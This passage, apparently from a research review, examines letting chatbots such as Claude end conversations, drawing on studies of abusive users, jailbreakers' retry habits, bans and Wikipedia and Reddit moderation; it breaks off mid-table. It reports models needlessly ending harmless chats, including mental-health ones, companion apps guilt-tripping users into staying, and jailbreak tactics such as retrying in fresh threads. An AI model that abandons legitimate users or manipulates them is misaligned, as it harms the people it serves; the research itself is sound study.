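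The simplest type politely avoided the subject, with a reply such as "I'd rather not talk about that." Another asked why the user had made the remark. A third, which the researchers called a *counter*, told the user that the remark was inappropriate. The empathetic type apologised for being unable to discuss the subject. Some replies also included the user's name, if the user had given it earlier, and some ended with a *redirect*, a question on a new topic such as the user's favourite musician.

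The researchers collected 13,276 offensive conversations. Their main measure was how often users offended again after the first reply (the re-offence ratio). They also counted how many turns passed before the next offence or, if there wasn't one, before the conversation ended.

| Reply | Re-offence ratio | Turns until next offence | Turns until end, if no further offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks why | 95% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
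| Asks why, with name | 95% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Avoids, with name | 94% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Avoids | 92% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Counters and redirects | 47% | 6.8 | 12.3 |
| Avoids and redirects | 47% | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| Empathises and redirects | 43% | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| Avoids and redirects, with name | 41% | 8.6 | 16.3 |

When the bot only refused politely, nearly every user either offended again on the next turn or stopped talking. Adding a question about another topic cut the re-offence ratio by about half, and users who didn't offend again kept talking for another 12 to 16 turns on average. Many offensive users were evidently willing to change the subject if the bot offered a new one.

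The other differences were much smaller. Using the user's name helped only when combined with a redirect, and people who volunteer a name may already differ from those who don't. Asking users why they had made a remark led to slightly more offences. Li and colleagues had hoped the question would make users reflect, but it mostly led them to repeat themselves. Part of the increase may have come from how they counted offences, because someone who honestly explained a remark might repeat the offensive word.

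The empathetic reply did about 3.5 percentage points better than polite avoidance when both included a redirect. Li and colleagues did not adjust this result for the number of comparisons they made, so it could be due to chance. It agrees with a laboratory study by Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020), in which empathetic replies to abuse did more than avoidance to produce emotions known to reduce aggression, and hostile replies did not. Li and colleagues did not test empathy without a redirect, so the Alexa experiment can't show whether empathy works alone.

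That laboratory study measured what volunteers said they felt. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) criticises an earlier experiment by Chin and Yi for instructing participants to abuse the system. The paper's own study has a different limitation, because it asked 472 online workers to judge how appropriate various replies to sexual remarks would be in a workplace. They rated polite refusal most appropriate, followed by giving no answer. Changing the subject ranked sixth out of twelve, and flirting and insulting the user back ranked last.

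In the Alexa study, refusing politely did little good and changing the subject did a lot, which nearly reverses part of that ranking. The two studies used different wording, and the workers were judging which responses were appropriate rather than effective, so they weren't necessarily wrong. But a provider that chose responses by asking people what seemed right could easily choose one that doesn't work. Whether people approve of exit options is similarly poor evidence of how an exit affects an abusive user.

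### What an exit has to beat

Li and colleagues also wanted to test love-withdrawal, but the competition's rules required them to keep customers satisfied. The closest they came to an exit was a refusal that gave the user nothing to respond to, but the bot stayed in the conversation, so the user could insult it again.

Their results nevertheless provide a baseline for judging an exit option. If a hundred users each make an offensive remark and the bot declines and changes the subject, about 47 will offend again in the same conversation. If the bot ends all hundred conversations instead, nobody can offend again in the same conversation, so a fair comparison has to count the people who open a new chat and offend there. If more than 47 do so, the exit has worked less well than changing the subject.

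Even if fewer than 47 do, the exit also cuts off the 53 who would have behaved, and who in the Alexa experiment went on for about another 13 turns. That's a loss for them and for the company. However, the 47% covers only one conversation. Li and colleagues did not follow users into later ones, so some of those who accepted the change of subject may have been just as offensive the next day. If an exit changed how people behaved in later conversations, it could be more useful than results from a single conversation suggest.

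Claude is supposed to try redirection several times before it leaves, so in practice the exit affects only users for whom redirection has failed. These users are likely to be harder to influence by any method. The alternative to leaving is another redirection, and the re-offence ratio after a first reply doesn't measure how well that would work for them. The whole log contained 49,511 offensive remarks, or 3.7 per offensive conversation, which suggests that a fair number of users kept going. Ending the conversation looks most reasonable for this group, since they have less civil conversation to lose.

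Li and colleagues also had an ethical worry about redirection. Alexa had a female voice by default, and more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual. A bot that cheerfully changes the subject could teach people that such remarks go unnoticed and reinforce stereotypes about how women should respond to abuse. Users are much less likely to miss the disapproval when a bot ends the conversation.

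Yet a bot can also express disapproval without leaving. In the Alexa experiment, replies that called the remark inappropriate and then changed the subject did about as well as those that only avoided it, so objecting did no measurable harm as long as the bot also offered a new topic. A provider can therefore tell users their behaviour is unacceptable without giving the bot an exit, although an exit might convince users who ignore words.

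Neither the Alexa experiment nor the test with Shelly appears to have been repeated with a language model, and redirection could be stronger or weaker there. A modern model can build on what the user has been talking about, while the Stanford bot drew on prepared replies. But people who said "let's chat" to Alexa had no particular task to finish. Someone who is swearing at Claude because it has repeatedly broken their code won't want to discuss musicians, and the best response is probably to fix the code. A jailbreaker is even harder to distract, because the forbidden subject is their reason for the conversation.

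## Exit options in deployed chatbots

In 2023, Microsoft let a chatbot end conversations, and at least two other companies have since done the same. None of them appears to have published data on what users did after a chatbot ended a conversation, so the evidence consists of company announcements, leaked instructions, complaints and a few experiments on the models.

### Bing Chat

Ensign and colleagues quote two of the instructions that led Bing Chat to end conversations. One told the model to stop responding and end the conversation whenever it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension" with the user. The other, from a copy posted online in February 2023, told it to "disengage gracefully" from adversarial users. Neither mentions a warning, and the threshold is far lower than Claude's. A user who argues with a chatbot about a wrong answer is in tension with it without abusing it or asking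 for anything forbidden.

Users complained that Bing ended conversations too often. One thread on Microsoft's support forum was titled "Bing keeps ending my conversation for no freaking reason". Ensign and colleagues think this happened because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial output.

The complaints suggest that some people could not tell what had triggered the exit. Users can't learn to avoid a penalty if they don't know what it is for, so Bing's exits may have annoyed people without teaching them anything. But the forum is poor evidence about adversarial users, because someone who was trying to provoke Bing had little reason to complain when it worked, and someone who gave up or went elsewhere may never have posted.

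### Auren and Seren

Elysian Labs built Auren and Seren to help subscribers with personal growth. The model decides how long to lock a user out, and repeated or very serious offences lead to longer lockouts. According to Ensign and colleagues, permanent blocks tend to follow only abuse or serious breaches of the terms of service. Their source is a March 2025 post on X about what the poster's team saw in testing, so it doesn't show how paying customers behaved.

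Partner-choice theory predicts a larger effect from this design than from Claude's, because a blocked subscriber loses something they pay for and can't get it back with a click. Starting with a short block may also limit resentment, as short exclusions did in Solda and Villeval's experiment when the group could have chosen longer ones.

Auren runs on Claude, so a blocked subscriber can still use Anthropic's own app to talk to a similar model with a milder exit option. Elysian Labs does not appear to have published figures on how many blocked users return, cancel or open another account.

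### Claude in chats and in code

Anthropic first gave Claude the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat interfaces, for use only as a last resort. By November 2026, Claude could also do this in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs software, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*.

Users of Claude Code may lose more when a conversation ends. A programmer who has spent an afternoon explaining a large project would keep the code but might have to explain the project again. The exit is therefore a stronger threat to people with work in progress, who are also likely to be swearing out of frustration. Claude's optional memory can make starting again easier by carrying context between chats.

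Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* that Anthropic had published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations. The closest substitute is an experiment in which Mehta gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an exit tool, with instructions that paraphrased Anthropic's public rules, and ran 96 conversations with scripted users. Each script had five to eight messages, which the software sent in order regardless of Claude's replies.

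| What the scripted user did | Conversations | Exits |
|---|---|---|
| Asked Claude to end the chat | 12 | 12 |
| Kept asking for forbidden content | 16 | 8 |
| Sent pointless messages such as "ping" | 8 | 2 |
| Was rude but wanted help with a task | 12 | 2 |
| Insulted Claude more and more harshly | 16 | 0 |
| Told Claude that it existed to serve them | 12 | 0 |
| Put emotional pressure on Claude to stay | 12 | 0 |
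| Expressed serious distress | 8 | 0 |

Claude left half of the conversations in which users kept asking for forbidden content, but none of the sixteen in which users only insulted it. The insults included no slurs, and sixteen conversations are too few to rule out a modest exit rate. If Claude left one in six such conversations on average, it would still stay in all sixteen about 5% of the time. But if the true rate is close to zero, the exit option would do little to deter abusive users who know this, however much they would lose if Claude left.

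Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* includes a welfare assessment of a model that the company decided not to make generally available. Mehta reports that in automated interviews, the model described its attitude to dealing with abusive users as "consistently negative" and, unprompted, listed the ability to leave some interactions among its wishes. When asked directly, however, it said that in most cases it would rather try to help abusive users than leave.

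Mehta also expected Claude to become firmer once it could leave, but found the reverse in the two most relevant categories. Another copy of Claude, which didn't know whether an exit tool had been available, rated how appeasing the replies were from 1 to 5. With the tool, the average was 0.47 points higher in conversations with verbal abuse and 0.44 points higher when users kept asking for forbidden content. These differences are small, and Mehta compared many categories and qualities, so some would probably appear by chance. If the effect is real, an abusive user might get a slightly softer response from a chatbot with an exit option.

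### Other companies

As of May 2026, Mehta knew of no publicly documented equivalent from OpenAI, Google or Meta, which fits the prediction that competition discourages companies from cutting users off.

Some companion apps instead try to stop the user from leaving. Mehta describes a study in which De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp examined 1,200 farewells in popular apps such as Replika and Chai. In 37% of them, the chatbot tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted that the user would miss something, or used similar tactics. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A company that profits from this engagement has little commercial reason to let its chatbot end conversations.

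### Anthropic's rule against cruelty

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has also prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic announced the change on 8 October in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The prohibition is in a list that otherwise mainly concerns harm to people, such as bullying them or encouraging them to hurt themselves.

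Anthropic says the rule is for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose" (CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*). The rule exempts common frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research.

These exemptions protect ordinary users, but abusive users can use them as excuses. Someone who enjoys tormenting Claude could present the torment as a horror story or an experiment, and Claude often couldn't tell. The rule would then change the user's tactics without reducing the cruelty.

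Some users may also insult a chatbot because they think it gives better answers that way. EconoTimes describes a 50-question test by Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar in which ChatGPT-4o averaged 84.8% with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the most polite. But an earlier study by Ziqi Yin and colleagues found that impolite wording often made performance worse. The rule may not cover users who are rude to get better answers, because their rudeness has a purpose. They would also be easier to deter than users who enjoy the abuse, because an exit takes away the help they want.

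The policy has a separate rule against deliberately bypassing Claude's safeguards without Anthropic's permission. A person who jailbreaks Claude as a private experiment may therefore break the policy without being cruel.

On Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's main response to cruelty is still to let Claude end the conversation. Accounts of Anthropic's rule against cruelty differ on what else might happen to users. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, pointed out that the new wording doesn't mention banning users. CubicleZombie (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude*, wrote on the technology site Slashdot that repeated cruelty could lead to account restrictions. Both are accurate. The rule includes no penalty, but Anthropic says elsewhere in the policy that it may warn, limit, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of a violation.

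The possibility of a ban increases the user's expected loss, though perhaps not by much. In the deterrence model's example with a close rival, a banned user loses 0.5 units, because they can switch to the rival. If one exit in a hundred led to a ban, the average loss per exit would rise by 0.005 units, compared with a gain of 1 unit from the abuse. A ban would matter more to users who strongly preferred Claude or overestimated the risk of a ban.

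The rule also applies to everyone who sends input to Anthropic's models, including developers and people using other companies' products built on Claude. But the reports describe ending conversations as the main response only on Claude.ai and in Claude Code. An abusive user might therefore find a product where the rule applies but the model can't end the conversation.

Anthropic publishes some enforcement figures, including 11.4 million accounts banned from January to June 2026, but that total predates the rule and doesn't show what followed an exit. Figures on exits alone wouldn't show their effect either. Suppose 60% of the users whose chats Claude ended did not abuse it again within a month. Perhaps 60% of equally abusive users would have stopped anyway, because they had calmed down or lost interest. Only a comparison with similar users whose chats stayed open could show whether the exit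 made a difference.

Comparing abuse before and after 12 November would also not be enough. The news coverage may have discouraged some people and made others curious to see whether they could trigger an exit. Any change in the model or in the mix of users over the same weeks would also affect the figures.

### When models choose to leave

Ensign and colleagues tested many more models than Mehta did and offered them an exit in three ways. The model could call a tool to end the conversation, as Claude does, or write a particular phrase that meant the same thing. In the third method, the researchers temporarily inserted a message to ask the model whether it wanted to leave. This required more computing, but a model might forget about a tool or phrase during a long conversation, and it could not forget the inserted question. Because the order of the answers could affect the choice, they put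 "leave" first in some tests and "continue" first in others.

To estimate how often models might leave real users, the researchers used a quarter of WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who had received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. They also used all of ShareGPT, which contains 95,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2B and GLM-4-32B, wrote new replies to every user message, with the earlier conversation as context.

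After correcting for two sources of error, the researchers estimated that models would leave 0.06 to 7% of real conversations, or 600 to 70,000 in every million. False exits had inflated the rates measured with the inserted question by about 22%, and models left up to four times as often when the transcript contained another model's replies. Part of that second increase may have come from GPT-4's standard refusal, which often made other models leave, for reasons the researchers did not understand. Claude's rate could lie outside the corrected range because Claude is a different model with its own instructions.

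The people in these chats never encountered an exit. They had written their messages to other chatbots, so their next message was the same whatever the new model did. The experiment therefore measures when models leave, but it can't show how a user would respond to a warning or a closed chat.

The researchers also categorized the 8,319 WildChat conversations that Qwen2.5-7B had left. They combined these with an existing set of harmful requests to create BailBench, a test with 1,630 prompts in 163 categories. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight models.

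These rates provide little information about abusive users, because BailBench doesn't include any. Each prompt is a single message, which can't represent someone who keeps insulting a model or repeating a request, and about 90% of the prompts ask for something harmful. The categories that the researchers found in the real conversations include abusive users, so some models do leave them, but the researchers don't give a separate rate for these users.

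For the jailbreak tests, the researchers placed a jailbreak and a compliant reply before each BailBench prompt. Two small Qwen models left without refusing in up to 34% of cases. The researchers also tested three versions of Qwen3-8B altered internally to suppress refusals. With some ways of offering the exit, the rate of leaving without refusing rose from 3% to as much as 31%. When the exit was offered through an inserted question, however, two of the three altered models left less often than the original.

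Even if exits catch some jailbreaks, they may not do so for long. The jailbreaks came largely from people who were trying to stop chatbots from refusing and had little reason to stop them from leaving as well. If exits began to block their attempts, jailbreakers could add an instruction never to end the conversation. Ensign and colleagues did not test whether that would work.

### Needless exits

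In these experiments, models sometimes ended conversations with users who had done nothing wrong. When Qwen left after an accurate correction, it wrote that it no longer trusted itself to give reliable information. Models also left when users mentioned writer's block, asked for an image the model couldn't create, or wanted to rename it. Harmless role-play sometimes led to exits too, perhaps because models associate role-play with jailbreaks.

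A needless exit can harm the user as well as waste their time. Ensign and colleagues warn that users could feel ashamed of a normal bodily function if a model leaves when they mention it. Models also left some conversations about mental health, where the user might badly need a reply.

In Mehta's experiment, Claude ended the conversation with two of the twelve users who were rude but wanted help with a task, and with none of the sixteen who were simply abusive. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, but the pattern is the opposite of what Anthropic intends.

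Even a low rate of mistaken exits can affect many people, because most conversations are not abusive. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is abusive, and that the model ends half of the abusive conversations and 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would end 500 abusive ones and 999 ordinary ones, so about two thirds of its exits would be mistakes. The irritation of ordinary users could dominate any average of user reactions, even if the exit restrained most of the abusive users.

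Anthropic's last-resort rule should reduce such mistakes. But Ensign and colleagues point out that it may also rule out exits in important cases.

### What users say about exits

Mehta describes discussions on Reddit, Hacker News and X in late 2025 in which some people approved of Claude's exit option and others criticised it. Some users said Claude had ended their chats over ordinary disagreements. Mehta stresses that these reports are not representative, and readers can't check whether the disagreements were as ordinary as the users say.

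The LessWrong commenter's objection that an exit is easy to get round also applies to jailbreakers. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* suggests that the exit could make jailbreaking harder, but a jailbreaker can edit the message that made Claude leave and try something else, keeping the long build-up that might otherwise have been lost.

The rule against cruelty drew a different kind of criticism. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a backlash and a debate about users' control and whether companies should treat software like a person. People who find that idea absurd may be less likely to feel guilty when Claude ends a conversation, and some may provoke it to do so to prove their point. But objecting to a policy is very different from abusing a chatbot, and most critics have probably never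 tried to trigger the exit.

No published survey appears to have asked chatbot users whether they know about exit options, whether a model has ever ended a conversation with them, or what they did next. A survey could reach people who moved to another company's chatbot, whom Anthropic's records would miss. But it would rely on honest answers, and people who enjoy abusing chatbots may not want to admit it or may exaggerate.

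## Jailbreakers after a refusal, a block or a ban

Chatbots refused requests, and companies banned users, long before Claude could end a chat. Refusals and bans differ from an exit, but both stop people who want forbidden output, and there are records of what some of those people did next. The chat logs and surveys mostly cover casual users, while the companies' threat reports cover organised groups with a specific goal, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

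### How often casual users try again

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. About two fifths of those who answered the question said a chatbot had refused them something. Of these, 107 had never tried to get the refused output anyway, 114 had tried once and 117 had tried several times, so about two thirds had tried at least once. Grosse and Ebert call all these attempts jailbreaking, including those by someone writing a book with a gory scene and someone who thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

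People don't try again after every refusal. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) covers 275,635 requests for stories in an enlarged version of WildChat, one of the collections that Ensign and colleagues used. Models refused about 23% of the explicit requests and 2% of the others. Of the sensitive requests that followed a refusal, 17% repeated the same text within two hours. After an answer, 8% did, presumably because some people wanted a second version of the story. The 17% is a minimum because the measure misses reworded requests, and it doesn't show how many people gave up.

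For the average user, about 36% of these repeats got past the refusal. Among people who had tried both ways, repeats succeeded 28% of the time in a new thread and only 7% in the same one. If every try had the same chance of success, it would take about 14 tries to succeed in the same thread and 4 in new ones. This is a problem for exit options, because closing a thread pushes the user to a new one, where repeats succeed more often. In the cost-per-success formula, the exit would raise *q* as well as adding the effort of restarting. The figures come from requests for stories to OpenAI's models, so Claude's could be different. Anthropic could also let Claude see, in the new chat, that it had just ended another one.

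When these users reworked an earlier request, the earlier version was in a different conversation 94% of the time. Someone who opens a new conversation for every version won't much mind losing one. Deshmukh and colleagues left out requests to revise a story within a chat, so the share would be lower for people who build up to something over a long conversation.

Some ordinary users do give up. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes undergraduates whose harmless requests ran into ChatGPT's stated limitations. One asked it to answer a job interview question. When it replied that it had no qualifications of its own, the student asked for advice instead and soon got a sample answer. Another asked it to compare two pages of a colouring book. It replied that it couldn't see the images, and the student typed "dumbass" and left. Departures like this may explain why such refusals were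 associated with less use of ChatGPT later. A provider could therefore lose users with harmless requests while people seeking forbidden content try again.

### Hostility after a refusal, and before one

Refusals may also make people angrier. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from a website where people compare models. The odds of a hostile message were about twice as high after a refusal (odds ratio 1.97), and still 1.72 times as high after controlling for whether the user's previous message was hostile.

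This is weak evidence that refusals provoke hostility. Models refuse most often when people ask for forbidden things, and such people may be more hostile to begin with. The word list used to detect hostility also counted jailbreak attempts, so some of the increase may be people retrying their jailbreaks. A second detector, OpenAI's moderation system, gave a similar result, but it mostly picked up requests for toxic content. Of 223 sampled messages that it flagged for harassment but the word list missed, only 18 attacked the model.

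Jailbreaks, demands and similar pressure fell from 1.14% of opening messages to 0.53% of second messages. Insults, threats and profanity rose from 0.84% of opening messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. The rise in insults is less certain, because 30% of the messages flagged as insults actually were insults, while 82% of those flagged as jailbreaks were jailbreaks.

Deshmukh and colleagues found the same pattern for jailbreaks. When a series of similar story requests contained a jailbreak, the opening request already had one 83% of the time. But they grouped requests by shared wording, so if a user rewrote the whole request after a refusal, it would look like the start of a new series.

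On this evidence, many jailbreakers prepare their attempts before the conversation starts. A last-resort exit like Claude's is better timed for users who become more abusive as a conversation goes on.

Many jailbreakers paste in prompts that someone else wrote, so they lose almost nothing when the chat closes. *WildChat* (2024) reports that many of the jailbreak prompts in the collection it introduced were exact copies of ones circulating online. One appeared 408 times, sent by 56 users. In Zeng and colleagues' data, 6,403 flagged jailbreaks contained only 2,199 different texts.

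### Why people attempt jailbreaks

A user's motive affects whether an exit deters or attracts them. Grosse and Ebert asked people why they had tried to get output that a chatbot had refused to give, and allowed more than one answer. Testing the chatbot's limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and wanting specific information (120) were about equally common. Only the people who wanted information clearly needed the chatbot to answer. Someone testing limits also learns something from an exit, and someone there for fun may enjoy it.

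In the two months after ChatGPT's release, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models (*Summon a Demon and Bind it*, 2023). Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One said that jailbreaking had "become a game", and another set challenges for friends and family. Many were also worried about the technology and wanted to show the public how easily its safeguards failed.

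Status and money mattered as well. Many mentioned the credit they got for contributing to online discussions, and one had a post that about 100,000 people saw. Some were professionals, and one hoped to find paid work jailbreaking.

People like this might treat an exit as one more thing to beat. A screenshot of "Chat ended by Claude" might also attract attention online, although a working jailbreak would presumably attract more. People who share their results would also share what they had learned about the exit, which could also work against the provider.

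Most non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. If reopening a chat takes ten seconds, it adds about 1% to the shortest attacks. Losing an afternoon's conversation would be more annoying, but people who enjoy the attempts wouldn't much mind the lost time. One interviewee described getting "trapped for an hour or two" in experiments they had never meant to start.

Inie and colleagues found their interviewees through public discussions of jailbreaking, and all of them said they meant no harm. People who jailbreak chatbots to commit fraud had good reason to avoid such a study. They probably care less about status and more about whether the output is worth the effort, so an exit that added to that effort might deter them more easily, though it might also just send them elsewhere.

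### Why a count of bans can't measure deterrence

A user loses more from a ban than from a closed chat, and Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. Six months later, it reported 690,000. Anthropic's January 2026 update put the total for the second half of 2025 at 1.45 million. The total then rose nearly eightfold, to 11.4 million, in the first half of 2026.

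The totals may have risen because Claude had more users or because Anthropic got better at catching offenders, so the increase doesn't show that bans deterred people in early 2025 but no longer did a year later. The totals also include people who used Claude from an unsupported country or broke some other term of service, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were jailbreakers.

A ban count can be higher when bans deter more people. Suppose a company bans 1,000 people with one account each. If 900 of them never return and the other 100 each open ten more accounts, all of which the company catches, it will have banned 2,000 accounts. If all 1,000 return and the company catches none of them, the bans will have deterred nobody, but the count will be only 1,000. Neither count includes people who heard about the bans and never tried a jailbreak.

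Appeals provide limited evidence about mistaken bans. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11%. Tens of thousands of people therefore lost access for a time because of bans the company later reversed. The higher reversal rate may mean that Anthropic banned more people wrongly, or just that it became more willing to admit mistakes.

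Anthropic's usage policy prohibits banned users from returning through a new account, an existing one or someone else's, and prohibits others from helping them return. Anthropic evidently expects some banned users to try. It doesn't publish how many try, which would be much more useful for judging deterrence than the number of bans.

### Groups that come back

AI companies publish threat reports on misuse they have found, and some cases show what organised groups did after a refusal or a ban. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "Stop News", a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

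In 2024, OpenAI disrupted another operation, which it called "A2Z". In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation that OpenAI then linked to the same people. The group appears to have moved to Anthropic's models after the disruption, but it may have been using both companies' models all along. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published the details. Otherwise, OpenAI would have thought it had deterred the group, and Anthropic would have taken it for a new offender.

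Some groups kept using ChatGPT but changed how they used it. After ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests from a Russian-speaking malware developer, the developer used several accounts to ask mostly for things that were not harmful in themselves. OpenAI eventually banned the accounts, but a model that ended conversations only after repeated harmful requests might have had no reason to end these. A scam network asked ChatGPT to remove em dashes from the text it wrote, apparently because people online had begun to treat them as a sign of AI. Groups that follow public discussion this closely would soon learn what triggers an exit.

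After banning a scam network in Cambodia, OpenAI took steps to make it harder for the same people to regain access, and shared identifying details with other companies and the authorities. Sharing these details makes it harder for them to move to a rival as well as to start again.

These reports show that some determined groups return, adapt or move, but not how often. Groups that give up after one refusal are unlikely to appear in a threat report, and groups that move unnoticed can't appear in one. The groups also have staff and employers, so a scam worker whose chat closes still has to find another way to finish the job.

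### Models that nobody else controls

The most detailed case of a group going elsewhere is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The person also used ChatGPT to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and used AI models, especially Chinese ones, that it ran on its own machines.

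The refusal hardly hindered this group, and the user kept using ChatGPT because it was still useful for editing. An exit would have closed one chat, and the user could have brought the next status report to another. However, this account comes from the group's own reports, which may be exaggerated and don't show that a local model did the work ChatGPT had refused. An organisation with hundreds of staff could also have planned the campaign without any AI.

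An exit option is hardest to enforce when jailbreakers move to open-weight models. Claude can end a chat because Anthropic's software carries out the command. A person who runs a model at home also controls the software around it, and can set it to ignore the command or leave the command out. Even a model that tends to leave jailbroken conversations, as some of those in Ensign and colleagues' tests did, would then have no way to leave. There is also no account to ban, and no company sees the chat.

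In return, the user needs suitable hardware, time to set it up, and a model good enough for the purpose. This one-off setup is a modest burden for an organised group, which can use it for thousands of requests. A curious person who wants to see a chatbot break its rules once is less likely to bother. Casual users also have easier alternatives. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 93% of respondents used ChatGPT, 36% Copilot and 21% Gemini, so many already used more than one chatbot.

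Some users seem to choose permissive models before anyone has stopped them. Zeng and colleagues compared 24 models by the share of opening messages that the moderation system flagged for harassment or hate. The share ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%, a 36-fold difference, or 15-fold with duplicates removed. For messages sent after a model had replied, it ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%. Opening messages can't have been a reaction to the model's behavior in that conversation, so Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the users each model attracts. With some exceptions, models without safety training attracted the most hostility.

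The data don't show whether each user picked their model or the website assigned it, and they contain no user identifiers, so nobody can follow a person from one model to another. But the result suggests that a model with an exit option could receive fewer jailbreak attempts simply because jailbreakers had moved to a model without one.

### Automated attackers

A script can also send jailbreaks. Inie and colleagues studied only people who wrote their own attacks, but they cite several tools that researchers had built to generate attacks automatically. A script doesn't feel shut out, so the ostracism experiments don't apply to it, and it doesn't enjoy provoking Claude into leaving. Leaving could still add to the time and expense of running the attack.

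Suppose each automated attempt costs one cent and one in a thousand succeeds, so a success costs $10 on average. If every attempt ends in an exit but the script can open a new chat for free, a success still costs $10. If one attempt in ten also leads to a ban, and a replacement account costs $2, the average cost of an attempt rises to 21 cents and a success costs $210.

The burden a ban places on a jailbreaker depends on how hard it is to get another account. Anthropic prohibits automated account creation and stolen payment methods, both of which would make replacement accounts easier to get. If these rules are hard to evade, even a script that keeps trying becomes expensive to run. But its owner can also use it on another company's model or an open-weight one.

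## Bans on social platforms: reform, return and migration

Social platforms have been banning users for much longer than AI companies have. Much of the activity on these platforms is public, so outside researchers can follow the same users for months. They have measured how many behave better after a ban, how many offend again and how many leave.

### Warnings

Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested in *Short of Suspension* whether warning people that they could be suspended from Twitter reduces their hateful language. The researchers used six accounts to find users who were likely to be suspended and tag them in public warnings, according to Popular Science's *Polite warnings are surprisingly good at reducing hate speech on social media*. Hateful language fell in the short term. The politer messages, which began by acknowledging the user's right to self-expression, reduced it by 15 to 20%,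 according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings may reduce hate speech on Twitter, new study finds* (2021). The effect was gone a month later.

The warning alone changed what people wrote, which is deterrence. The people who sent the warnings couldn't suspend anyone themselves, so a warning from Claude might work better because Claude can carry out its threat. It might also work less well, because Claude only closes a thread, while Twitter suspends the whole account. The effect was short-lived, but that matters less for Claude, whose warning comes just before the exit and has to work only for the next few messages.

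Warnings can also provoke people. Twitter tested a prompt that appeared when someone was about to post a toxic tweet. The prompt reduced toxic tweets overall, but a small minority of users edited their tweets to make them worse, according to *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024).

### Temporary blocks on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer moderators can block an editor for a set time, typically about a day. Blocked editors can still write on their own discussion page, where they can appeal. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, followed 6,026 people after their first block for offences such as personal attacks, harassment and repeatedly undoing other people's edits. They excluded people with less than a month's history or fewer than eight comments, to filter out accounts that existed only to cause trouble.

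Within six months, 38.5% of the blocked Wikipedia editors had received another block, 15.4% of them within a week. (The paper's introduction gives a lower six-month figure, 18%, for "established members".) Another 30% stopped commenting within six months, though some of them may also have reoffended first. A third of those who left did so during the block. Just under half of all the editors never received a second block, but that includes people who had left. Some of them may have come back under a new name, which is easy to do on Wikipedia.

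Editors blocked for more than a day were about as likely to reoffend as those with shorter blocks, but more of them quit within a month (30% against 24%). Moderators may have given worse offenders longer blocks, which could hide some deterrent effect. Still, the pattern resembles the one with Shelly, the robot tortoise, whose longest retreat made children leave.

How people saw the block seems to have mattered more. Editors who apologised were less likely to reoffend, and those who challenged the moderators with direct questions were more likely to. Editors also reoffended less if a moderator had shortened their block, although half of these blocks were shortened by 22 hours or less. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil think that a successful appeal made the system seem fair. But moderators mostly shorten blocks for people who admit fault and promise to stop, and such people may have been more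 willing to change anyway. A chatbot could copy this practice by reopening a thread for a user who apologises, though an apology to a machine is easy to fake.

The most active editors were less likely to leave during a block, but more likely to reoffend than other editors with at least as many later opportunities to do so. This suggests that having more to lose did not make them more careful. Many of the repeat offenders had been in long exchanges with a small group of people, so unfinished quarrels may have outweighed the risk of another block. Heavy users of Claude might likewise be no easier to deter than occasional ones.

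### Closing a forum but not the accounts

In 2015 Reddit closed several of its forums, called subreddits, including r/fatpeoplehate, which existed to ridicule fat people, and a smaller racist forum. The members kept their accounts. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues matched each regular member with a similar user of other forums, based on account age, number of posts and ratings from other users.

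| After the 2015 closures | Stopped posting | Deleted the account |
|---|---|---|
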